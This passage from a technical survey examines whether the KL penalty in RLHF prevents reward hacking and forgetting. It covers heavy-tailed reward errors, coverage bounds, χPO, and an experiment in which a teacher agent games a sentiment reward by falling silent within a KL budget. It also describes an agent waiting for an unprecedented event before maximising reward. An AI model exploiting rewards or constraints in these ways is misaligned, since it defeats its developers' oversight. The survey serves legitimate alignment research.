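A recent experiment suggests that the penalty's exact form matters more than we would expect if the penalty were only a form of early stopping. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty over successive rounds of training. The first keeps the reference model fixed and reduces β to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on. The second keeps β fixed and replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round.

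In theory, resetting the reference policy is equivalent to lowering β. Each reset multiplies the previous target by exp(r(y)/β) again, so after i rounds the target is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(i · r(y)/β), which is also the target for a coefficient of β/i. In the experiments, lowering β gave clearly better gold rewards than keeping it fixed, but the resets did better still. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to the penalty keeping the policy near the region that had worked in the previous round. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, so this may be related to the result that Gao and colleagues could not explain.

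Other researchers object that the penalty controls how far the policy moves from the reference model but not in which direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which makes this objection, varied β for a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but also restricted its exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates for which the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward, at a moderate KL divergence.

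*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing the KL penalty, at several coefficients, with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of response the reward model was trained on. With the KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only close to the initial policy. The other method avoided overoptimisation even at larger divergences than those at which the penalty failed. A limit on distance from the initial policy is therefore safe only if the reward model is reliable in every direction up to that limit, and it also rules out good responses further away that the reward model could have scored correctly.

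## When a small KL divergence guarantees true quality

The gold-model experiments measured what KL limits did for particular reward models. Proving that a limit protects quality in general requires an assumption about the reward model's errors. Write the score of a response as

U = V + X

where V is the response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. A policy with a low KL divergence can still have a poor V, and whether it does depends mostly on the errors on responses that the reference model almost never gives.

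### Huge errors on rare responses

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) classifies errors by how quickly larger ones become rare among the reference model's responses. The error distribution has a light tail if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially fast with their size, as in a bell curve. It has a heavy tail if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential, for example if the chance of an error above t is 1/t².

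"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, some policy can reach any given average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy can be built by raising the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities unchanged among those responses and among the rest. The average score then rises by at least about c.

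Suppose the tail is 1/t², with c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The reference model exceeds the threshold once in 10^12 responses and the new policy once in 100,000. The divergence is

0.00001 × log(0.00001 / 10^−12) + 0.99999 × log(0.99999) ≈ 0.00015 nats

At β = 0.02, the penalty is three millionths of a unit of reward, while the gain is at least 10. Raising the threshold to a billion gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0000002 nats.

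With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^−t, the same move produces a large divergence. The log ratio is now about 1,000,000, so the divergence is about 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 nats. Raising the threshold does not reduce it, because the log ratio grows as fast as the probability c/t shrinks. Any policy that raises the mean of this distribution by 10 has a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

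The heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference model in 99,999 of every 100,000 responses. If true utility has a light tail, a divergence near zero also keeps average utility near the reference model's, so the policy gets an enormous score without improving. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

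The formula for π* fails when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model. Its normaliser Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, is then infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Training could still end at a harmless policy, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with utility. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues' controller enforces. To make a rare exploit more extreme, a policy at its limit has to reduce KL elsewhere, either by using the exploit less often or by giving up ordinary quality. Once exploits supply most of the score, giving up quality lowers the score less.

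The same problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider discarding every response that scores below a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, the average utility of the remaining responses falls back to the unfiltered average as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error.

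### When a weaker penalty is better

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for error that has a light tail and is independent of utility. In that case, if utility has no upper limit, the utility of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This follows from the formula for π*, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so utility is distributed just as it would be under an error-free reward with the same β. An exactly exponential tail is an exception, since Z becomes infinite when β is small enough. Otherwise, the error only adds KL divergence without raising utility. Suppose V and X are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. At β = 0.5, utility rises by 2 and the divergence is 4 nats. With an error-free reward, the same gain would take only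 2 nats, and 4 nats would raise utility by 2.8.

These two theorems give little reason to rely on the penalty as a safeguard. When errors are independent and light-tailed, the developer gets more utility by weakening the penalty, and when they are heavy-tailed, even a strong penalty may not help. If the penalty does protect quality, it must do so when errors are moderate but related to quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama-7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked like bell curves. An outlier made the shape of Starling's score distribution on random tokens ambiguous.

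Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so they also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the best string they found in 1 per cent of its responses would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and an average score less than 0.03 higher. A policy that kept only the top one in about 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses would have the same divergence and a much higher average score. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

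The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as optimisation continued, which cannot happen if both assumptions hold. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors also tend to be bad, although OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than open reward models.

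Assuming that the error averages zero at every level of utility is not enough either. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A score of 10 then nearly always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error, because a response with a utility of 10 is far rarer. They say that average utility tends to 0 as the required score rises. It actually tends to 1, because the best of the mediocre responses can reach the required score with slightly smaller errors, but it still stops growing.

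A reward with upper and lower limits rules out the catastrophic case. But clipping rewards to impose those limits can create new errors if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Which responses the training data cover

Even when rewards are bounded, learning a reward model from a limited sample is still a problem. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) examine how far the model's accuracy on that sample carries over to a new policy.

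Suppose labellers compared responses drawn from the reference model, and the reward model's root-mean-square error on such responses is ε. To find the average error under another policy, weight each response by the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ ε · √C, where C = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

with the average in C taken over the policy's own samples. C is called the coverage coefficient. Subtracting 1 gives the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, apart from a factor of one half that Huang and colleagues include. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can stay small while C becomes enormous.

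Suppose a policy gives 1 per cent of its probability to a response that the reference model gives once in ten billion samples, and otherwise matches the reference model. Its KL divergence is about 0.17 nats, but its χ² divergence is about a million. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows an average error of 100 under the policy. An error of 10,000 on that one response would reach the bound, since by itself it makes ε equal to 0.1. No realistic set of labels would include the response.

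If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same response can do at most 0.01 units of damage. But KL limits are often much looser than 0.17 nats. A limit of 10 nats would let a policy put 46 per cent of its probability on this response. Conditioning on a one-in-22,000 event also gives a KL divergence of 10 nats, and its χ² divergence is about 22,000. A χ² limit of that size would keep the rare response to about 0.15 per cent of the policy's probability.

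*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model also has a bounded ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) on every response. The ratio in the example is 100 million at a KL divergence of 0.17 nats, so the bound can be too large to be useful.

In the heavy-tailed construction with a tail of 1/t², the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises, but the χ² divergence stays at about c², or 100.

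### Pessimism and a change to DPO

Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset, handle poor coverage with pessimism. They judge each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, so a policy that relies on responses the data barely covers gets a low estimate.

A χ² penalty limits how much the penalised score can overstate a policy's advantage over the reference model. The reward model can overestimate a policy by at most ε · √C, and a penalty of β · C deducts more than that once C is large. The difference, ε · √C − β · C, is at most ε²/(4β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 0.05, however far the policy has moved from the reference model. The KL penalty sets no such limit. For the policy with the rare response, it deducts less than 0.01, while the overestimate could be 100.

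Huang and colleagues build this into DPO with a change to one line. Where DPO uses β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the implied reward, their method, χPO, uses

β · (π(y)/π_ref(y) + log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])

and clips extreme differences. This corresponds to a χ² penalty plus a KL penalty. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation needs. Under a KL penalty alone, training can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. The added ratio reduces this to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.02, the limit falls from about 5 × 10^21 to 51.

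They illustrate the difference with four possible responses. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 1/2. Two rare responses, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0, each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled comparisons. The fourth response is common and worthless. Quite often the dataset contains neither rare response, so the reward model may rank them in the wrong order.

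Suppose it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. The KL-penalised target gives 96 per cent of its probability to the worthless rare response and has a true reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference model. The target with both penalties gives 99 per cent to the safe response and has a true reward of 0.50. In this example, the KL penalty alone would work if β were raised to 0.15, because its target would then give 94 per cent to the safe response. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to show that DPO can fail at every β.

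Their main theorem shows that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Like RLHF reward models, the theorem assumes that scalar rewards explain people's choices. The paper proves that no algorithm can give the same guarantee for preferences that no scalar reward can represent. The theorem offers little help in choosing β for a real model, because its constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

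Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of summaries that beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
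| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is smaller than the standard errors. χPO degrades much less than DPO when β is small or training is long, but its best result is hardly better than DPO's. It must be more robust partly because it penalises more at the same β, since it combines the KL penalty with a χ² penalty and its policies stayed closer to the reference model. As in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO's collapse is weak evidence about an explicit KL penalty.

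### Fewer labels, for a different objective

Other theoretical results are more favourable to the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the number of labels a learner needs to come within a tolerance ε of the best possible value grows as 1/ε². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that with the penalty, the number can grow as only 1/ε once ε is small, provided the reference model covers the possible responses well.

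The improvement comes from the identity that a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is β · KL(π || π*). An error of δ in a reward changes the log probabilities by about δ/β, and the KL divergence between two nearby distributions is proportional to the square of that change. Multiplying by β gives a shortfall proportional to δ²/β. With n labels, δ shrinks as 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. Without the penalty, a small error can make the learner switch entirely to a slightly worse response, and the shortfall is then proportional to δ.

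The gain depends on β. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, considers tasks with many steps and a learner that can try any action in any situation. Apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the task, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/(ε · max(ε, β)), and no algorithm can do better over the relevant range. For ε = 0.01, this expression equals 100 at β = 1, 5,000 at β = 0.02, and 10,000 at β = 0.001, which is the same as without a penalty.

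*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a fixed dataset, the faster rate requires the reference model to cover π*, and that a pessimistic algorithm achieves it. For a class of divergences that curve more strongly than KL, the faster rate requires neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) nearly determines the best achievable error for a finite set of responses. The error shrinks as C/(βn) under a strong penalty and as √(C/n) under a weak one, where C is now the largest ratio of π* to π_ref. In the three-reply example from the first section, this ratio is 4.2 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.1, so weakening the penalty also makes the target harder to learn.

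A learner that collects labels during training can explore what the reference model misses. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this case without an added coverage assumption. As its title indicates, the learner's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

All these faster rates apply to the penalised objective. Zhao, Ji and colleagues point out that learning to maximise plain reward still takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples. Liu explains that using the penalty only as an aid to finding the policy with the highest reward requires β to be about as small as ε or smaller, which removes the advantage. A very strong penalty makes data unnecessary for scoring well on the penalised objective. For single responses with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference model itself comes within 1/(8β) of the best penalised score,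 or 0.0125 at β = 10, even if its responses are poor.

The theorems also assume that the learner's set of possible reward functions includes the true one, so that enough labels would remove the errors. They do not cover labellers who consistently prefer a persuasive falsehood. The theory shows that learning takes fewer labels when closeness to the reference model is valued for its own sake, but it gives much less support for using the penalty to correct a flawed reward.

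### A reference model that imitates someone trustworthy

For safety, one might want the reference model to represent a careful person, but as Cohen and colleagues object, it only predicts that person.

A policy's KL divergence from a person can be large even when the policy's divergence from a predictor and the person's divergence from that predictor are both small. Suppose the person never takes some action and the predictor gives it a probability of 1 per cent. The person's divergence from the predictor is then about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the predictor has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the person.

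Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For any program that describes the person, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues maximum reward. Both programs make the same predictions before the event, so data from before it cannot distinguish them. The predictor must therefore keep giving the second program some weight. Each additional bit of program length halves that weight, which adds about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. If the event and the goal are simple to describe, an agent can wait for the event and then obtain near-maximal reward with only a modest KL divergence over its whole lifetime.

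More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues show that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their experiment tests part of this argument on a real model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, while Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the reference model. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The researchers could not find a constant β that worked, because the reward from a high-scoring strategy outweighed a small penalty, while a large penalty prevented learning. They therefore gave the agent a strict KL budget for each 256-token episode.

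When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into an episode. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After those, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the unmodified model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

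Ten nats corresponds to a rarity of about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a human teacher would answer a student with repeated silence even that often, so the agent had probably drifted further from people than from the model of people. They acknowledge that Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor and that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to whether it is optimal. Still, the learned policy exploited the predictor's tendency to continue a simple pattern. Longer episodes with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of silences, even though the KL per token was lower, so developers should look at the total.

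They propose a pessimistic reference model, which would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person gives it, and use the leftover probability to ask for help. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, a policy's KL divergence from this model is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this model for a language model, and an agent kept this close to human behaviour might lose some of its superhuman ability.

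### Sentences and plans

The silent teacher example supports the common informal objection that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to control their purpose. A model could write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to a plan to exploit the reward.

The KL penalty usually applies to a plan only once, when the policy adopts it. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of gibberish, each a hundredth as probable under the reference model as under the policy. The log ratio for the response is 921 nats, which at β = 0.02 reduces the reward by 18 units. If the reference model would adopt a bad plan once in 1,000 responses and then carry it out fluently, a policy that always adopts the plan has a log ratio of 6.9 nats. That reduces the reward by 0.14 units, whether the plan takes 50 tokens or 5,000. The penalty therefore discourages gibberish much more strongly than a bad plan that is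 only mildly unusual under the reference model.

When actions affect an outside world, small changes can also add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated controller that supplies insulin to diabetic patients and whose reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original policy in every decision, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

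They recommend comparing occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. Their theorem assumes only that the proxy reward has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under the original policy. Measuring each improvement in standard deviations under that policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1 guarantee a true improvement of 0.5. If the same proxy improvement requires a χ² divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25 and guarantees no improvement. The theorem does not need independent errors. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities alone, no comparable bound exists in general.

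They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward at each penalty's best coefficient, with higher values better.

| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
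| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

Each penalty prevented the worst damage. In glucose control, nearly all the further gain came from measuring occupancy instead of actions, while in the gridworld most of it came from using χ². Each result uses the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally couldn't observe.

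In ordinary RLHF the model gives one response and the episode ends, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. In this setting the χ² penalty scored only 0.13 higher than KL, less than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where a fluent and fairly ordinary command can put the model in a situation the reference model would rarely reach.

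## Whether the penalty preserves what the model already knew

A language model has many abilities that its RLHF prompts don't exercise, such as translating French or answering questions about a news article. Training that raises the reward on one set of prompts can damage these abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Preventing it was one of the first reasons given for using the KL penalty. In the most direct test of this claim, reported in an appendix to the InstructGPT paper, the penalty did not prevent the forgetting.

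### InstructGPT's test of a larger penalty

Ouyang and colleagues compared four kinds of model on public tests. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about passages, and DROP often requires counting or arithmetic. The scores below are for prompts that included a few solved examples. Both RLHF models were trained with the standard β of 0.02.

| Test | Parameters | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining gradients |
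| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 | 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 175 billion | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3 billion | 25.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 175 billion | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 1.3 billion | 31.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| French to English | 175 billion | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The researchers tested whether a stronger penalty could replace the pretraining gradients by removing those gradients from the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training and raising β in steps to 2.0, 100 times the standard value. They also used the original GPT-3 as the reference model instead of the supervised one. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell considerably. Training with the pretraining gradients at a coefficient γ of 20 or more restored both scores and lowered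 the reward only slightly.

Changing the reference model makes this a fairer test. At 1.3 billion parameters, the supervised model had already lost 12 points on SQuADv2, and a penalty that pulls the policy towards that model does not push it to recover them. (The RLHF runs started from a different supervised model, which may have lost less because it was trained for fewer passes and with some pretraining text mixed in.) Penalising drift from GPT-3 itself could in principle have recovered the lost points, but Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with either reference model.

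A β of 2.0 is also a very strong penalty. If rewards on GPT-3's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at β = 2 has a KL divergence from GPT-3 of only an eighth of a nat. A policy near that optimum would answer customers' prompts almost exactly as GPT-3 does. Unless training stopped far short of the optimum, the model had become very close to GPT-3 on its training prompts but was still worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension.

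The pretraining gradients have limits too. When the prompt contained no solved examples, RLHF lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding the gradients raised it only to 15.2. In a run twice the usual length, the smallest model's scores on both reading tests started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them. The extra data also doubled the training time.

Preserving a model's old behaviour can also preserve its faults. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 19 per cent of questions in a plain question-and-answer format. RLHF raised this to 52 per cent, but only to 29 per cent when pretraining gradients were added. The largest model kept most of its improvement with the added gradients.

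### Why closeness on some prompts does not protect others

Training on customers' requests can make a model worse at DROP's reading comprehension questions because all prompts share the same weights. The penalty is an average over the policy's responses to the training prompts, in this case customers' requests. A change in the weights that damages reading comprehension therefore raises the penalty only if it also alters those responses.

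The pretraining gradients act on a much wider range of text. Raising the average log probability of that text is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the text's distribution to the policy. The pretraining term is therefore also a divergence penalty, but it covers different text from the usual penalty and uses the opposite direction of KL. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data are what matters. This is plausible, but their experiment changes the text and the direction together.

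### Forgetting as drift from the original distribution

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues obtained a result more favourable to the penalty, but they meant something different by forgetting. Their paper's title describes fine-tuning "with no catastrophic forgetting", where forgetting means losing the model's original distribution over texts. They measured this by the KL divergence from the original model and by two scores for variety, based on repetition within a text and similarity between texts. They did not test the models on other tasks.

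"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" compares ways of fine-tuning GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, to satisfy six simple constraints. Two required a particular word, "amazing" or "WikiLeaks", two required a word from a list on politics or science, and two required a positive or negative tone according to a classifier. Plain reinforcement learning quickly satisfied the constraints, but the policy drifted far from GPT-2 and its texts became much less varied. Adding a KL penalty limited the drift, but variety still fell and training was very unstable. Generative distributional control, which trains towards an explicit target distribution, stayed closer to GPT-2 and kept more variety.

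The penalty helps here because the policy writes whole texts without a prompt. It applies to samples from the same distribution that the researchers want to preserve, so there is no gap between training prompts and other prompts.

Drift is still an imperfect measure of forgetting, because it includes the change that the developer asked for. GPT-2 used "amazing" in about one text in 10,000, so a policy that always uses it must have a divergence of at least log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A policy that uses it in half its texts needs only 3.9 nats. So a method can seem to forget less because it has learned less. This may have helped distributional control in the comparison, because its original version never got "amazing" into half its texts with small batches. The improved version, which subtracts a baseline, did so after a million samples.

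### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models trained by reinforcement learning can forget very little even without a KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty isn't what protects old abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL term, and others with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

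They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, commonsense completion and programming. As the new skill improved, these scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply for mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference when they tested it on opening and closing drawers.

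The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition task, where the researchers could run training to completion, it explained 96 per cent. Reverse KL explained 93 per cent in that task, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34 and 58 per cent.

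They argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it is on-policy: the model learns from responses it has just written. Consider again a model that gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. The closest policy that is always correct is Dymetman's filtered model, which gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and has a reverse KL of 0.92 nats. A policy that always gives the second answer has a reverse KL of 2.30 nats. Supervised training will produce that policy if whoever wrote the examples preferred the second answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the first answer three times as often as the second, and no example writer's preference affects the training.

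Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy. The proof treats each update as discarding the wrong answers and then fitting the policy exactly to the rest. Real updates take only a small step in that direction, and the paper acknowledges that neural networks do not generally satisfy its conditions.

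In the example, if each answer has its own logit and we follow the exact gradient, the odds between the two correct answers grow from 3:1 to about 24:1 by the time the policy is right 99 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the starting policy is then 1.02 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy. The policy has nearly dropped one of its correct answers while staying fairly close to where it started. This may be why a model trained without a penalty can forget little and still lose so much variety.

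Two experiments support the view that closeness to the original network matters more than the algorithm. In the first, the image task, a network labelled pictures of digits. Any even digit was a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. The researchers found the always-correct labelling closest to the original network's guesses and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In the second experiment, supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting.

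Another experiment, on the chemistry questions, tested a rival explanation. Lai and colleagues had attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to learning from wrong answers as well as correct ones, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the advantage depended instead on whose answers the model learned from. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that trained on both correct and incorrect answers written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

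So some of the closeness to the original model that people credit to the KL penalty may come from on-policy sampling, which RLHF uses with or without the penalty. But the comparison depends on the supervised data. For mathematics, the worked solutions came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model with its own style of reasoning. Solutions closer to Qwen's own would presumably have done less damage.

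Shenfeld and colleagues measure divergence on the new task, where the usual penalty applies, and recommend that algorithms keep it small. InstructGPT's sweep more or less did this, but the reading scores did not recover. One difference is that the InstructGPT runs started from a supervised model that had already moved away from GPT-3. Making its responses resemble GPT-3's again on some prompts need not restore the weights that other prompts depend on. Divergence may also predict forgetting because both result from large changes to the network, and a penalty can shrink the divergence on the training prompts without reversing those changes. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still lack an account of the mechanism.

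### Penalising only changes among correct answers

On-policy training does not always protect old abilities. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, first on mathematics and then on general chat, using a learned reward model for the chat. Without a KL term, the smallest model's average score on three mathematics tests fell from 45.9 to 4.1 during the chat training.

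The kind of reward may explain the contrast with Shenfeld and colleagues' results. When every correct answer earns 1, many policies are equally good, and one of them is close to the starting model. A learned reward model gives nearly every response a different score, so the policy can always earn more by moving further. The chat stage was also longer, at 600 to 800 updates compared with 200 for mathematics. Some of the fall in test scores may be superficial, because the tests require an exact match and a model trained on chat may stop giving its answers in the required form.

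The paper proposes a narrower penalty, correctness-conditioned KL. It starts by splitting the forward KL into three parts:

KL(π_ref || π) = KL between the two models' rates of correct answers
+ Z_ref · KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺)
+ (1 − Z_ref) · KL(π_ref⁻ || π⁻)

Here Z_ref is the reference model's probability of a correct answer, π⁺ is the policy's distribution over correct answers only, and π⁻ is its distribution over wrong ones. The first term penalises the policy for becoming more accurate, and the last term penalises it for changing the mistakes it makes. The proposed penalty drops both and keeps only KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺).

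Suppose training raises the two correct answers in the example from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.24, and lowers the wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.04. The policy is now right 96 per cent of the time, and the odds between its correct answers are still 3 to 1. The full forward KL is 1.27 nats, but the correctness-conditioned KL is zero. If the odds had instead grown to 24 to 1, the conditioned KL would be 0.27 nats.

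To apply the penalty during the chat stage, the researchers sampled 512 of the old mathematics problems and saved the model's pre-chat answers to them. They computed every KL term only on these problems, not on the chat prompts. Unlike InstructGPT's penalty, these penalties therefore covered the ability the researchers wanted to protect. The "replay" row below is training on the saved correct answers without any correction for the policy's overall accuracy.

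| Training on chat | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No KL term | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Replay of correct answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
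| Correctness-conditioned KL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Forward KL on the old problems prevented much of the forgetting at every size. This fits the explanation of InstructGPT's failure, although the researchers did not compare it with an ordinary penalty on the chat prompts. Reverse KL was less reliable. At 4 billion parameters, it left the model far worse at mathematics than no penalty did. The researchers had chosen its coefficient, 0.001, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so it may have been wrong for the larger one.

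Comparing the full forward KL with the conditioned version gives an estimate of what is lost by applying the penalty uniformly. Retention of mathematics was almost the same, but the conditioned penalty gained about 7 points of chat score for the smallest model and only 1.5 and 1.2 for the larger ones. The chat scores come from the same reward model used in training, so they could include some overoptimisation. A separate language model graded a sample of responses, and its preferences matched the reward model's in about three quarters of comparisons.

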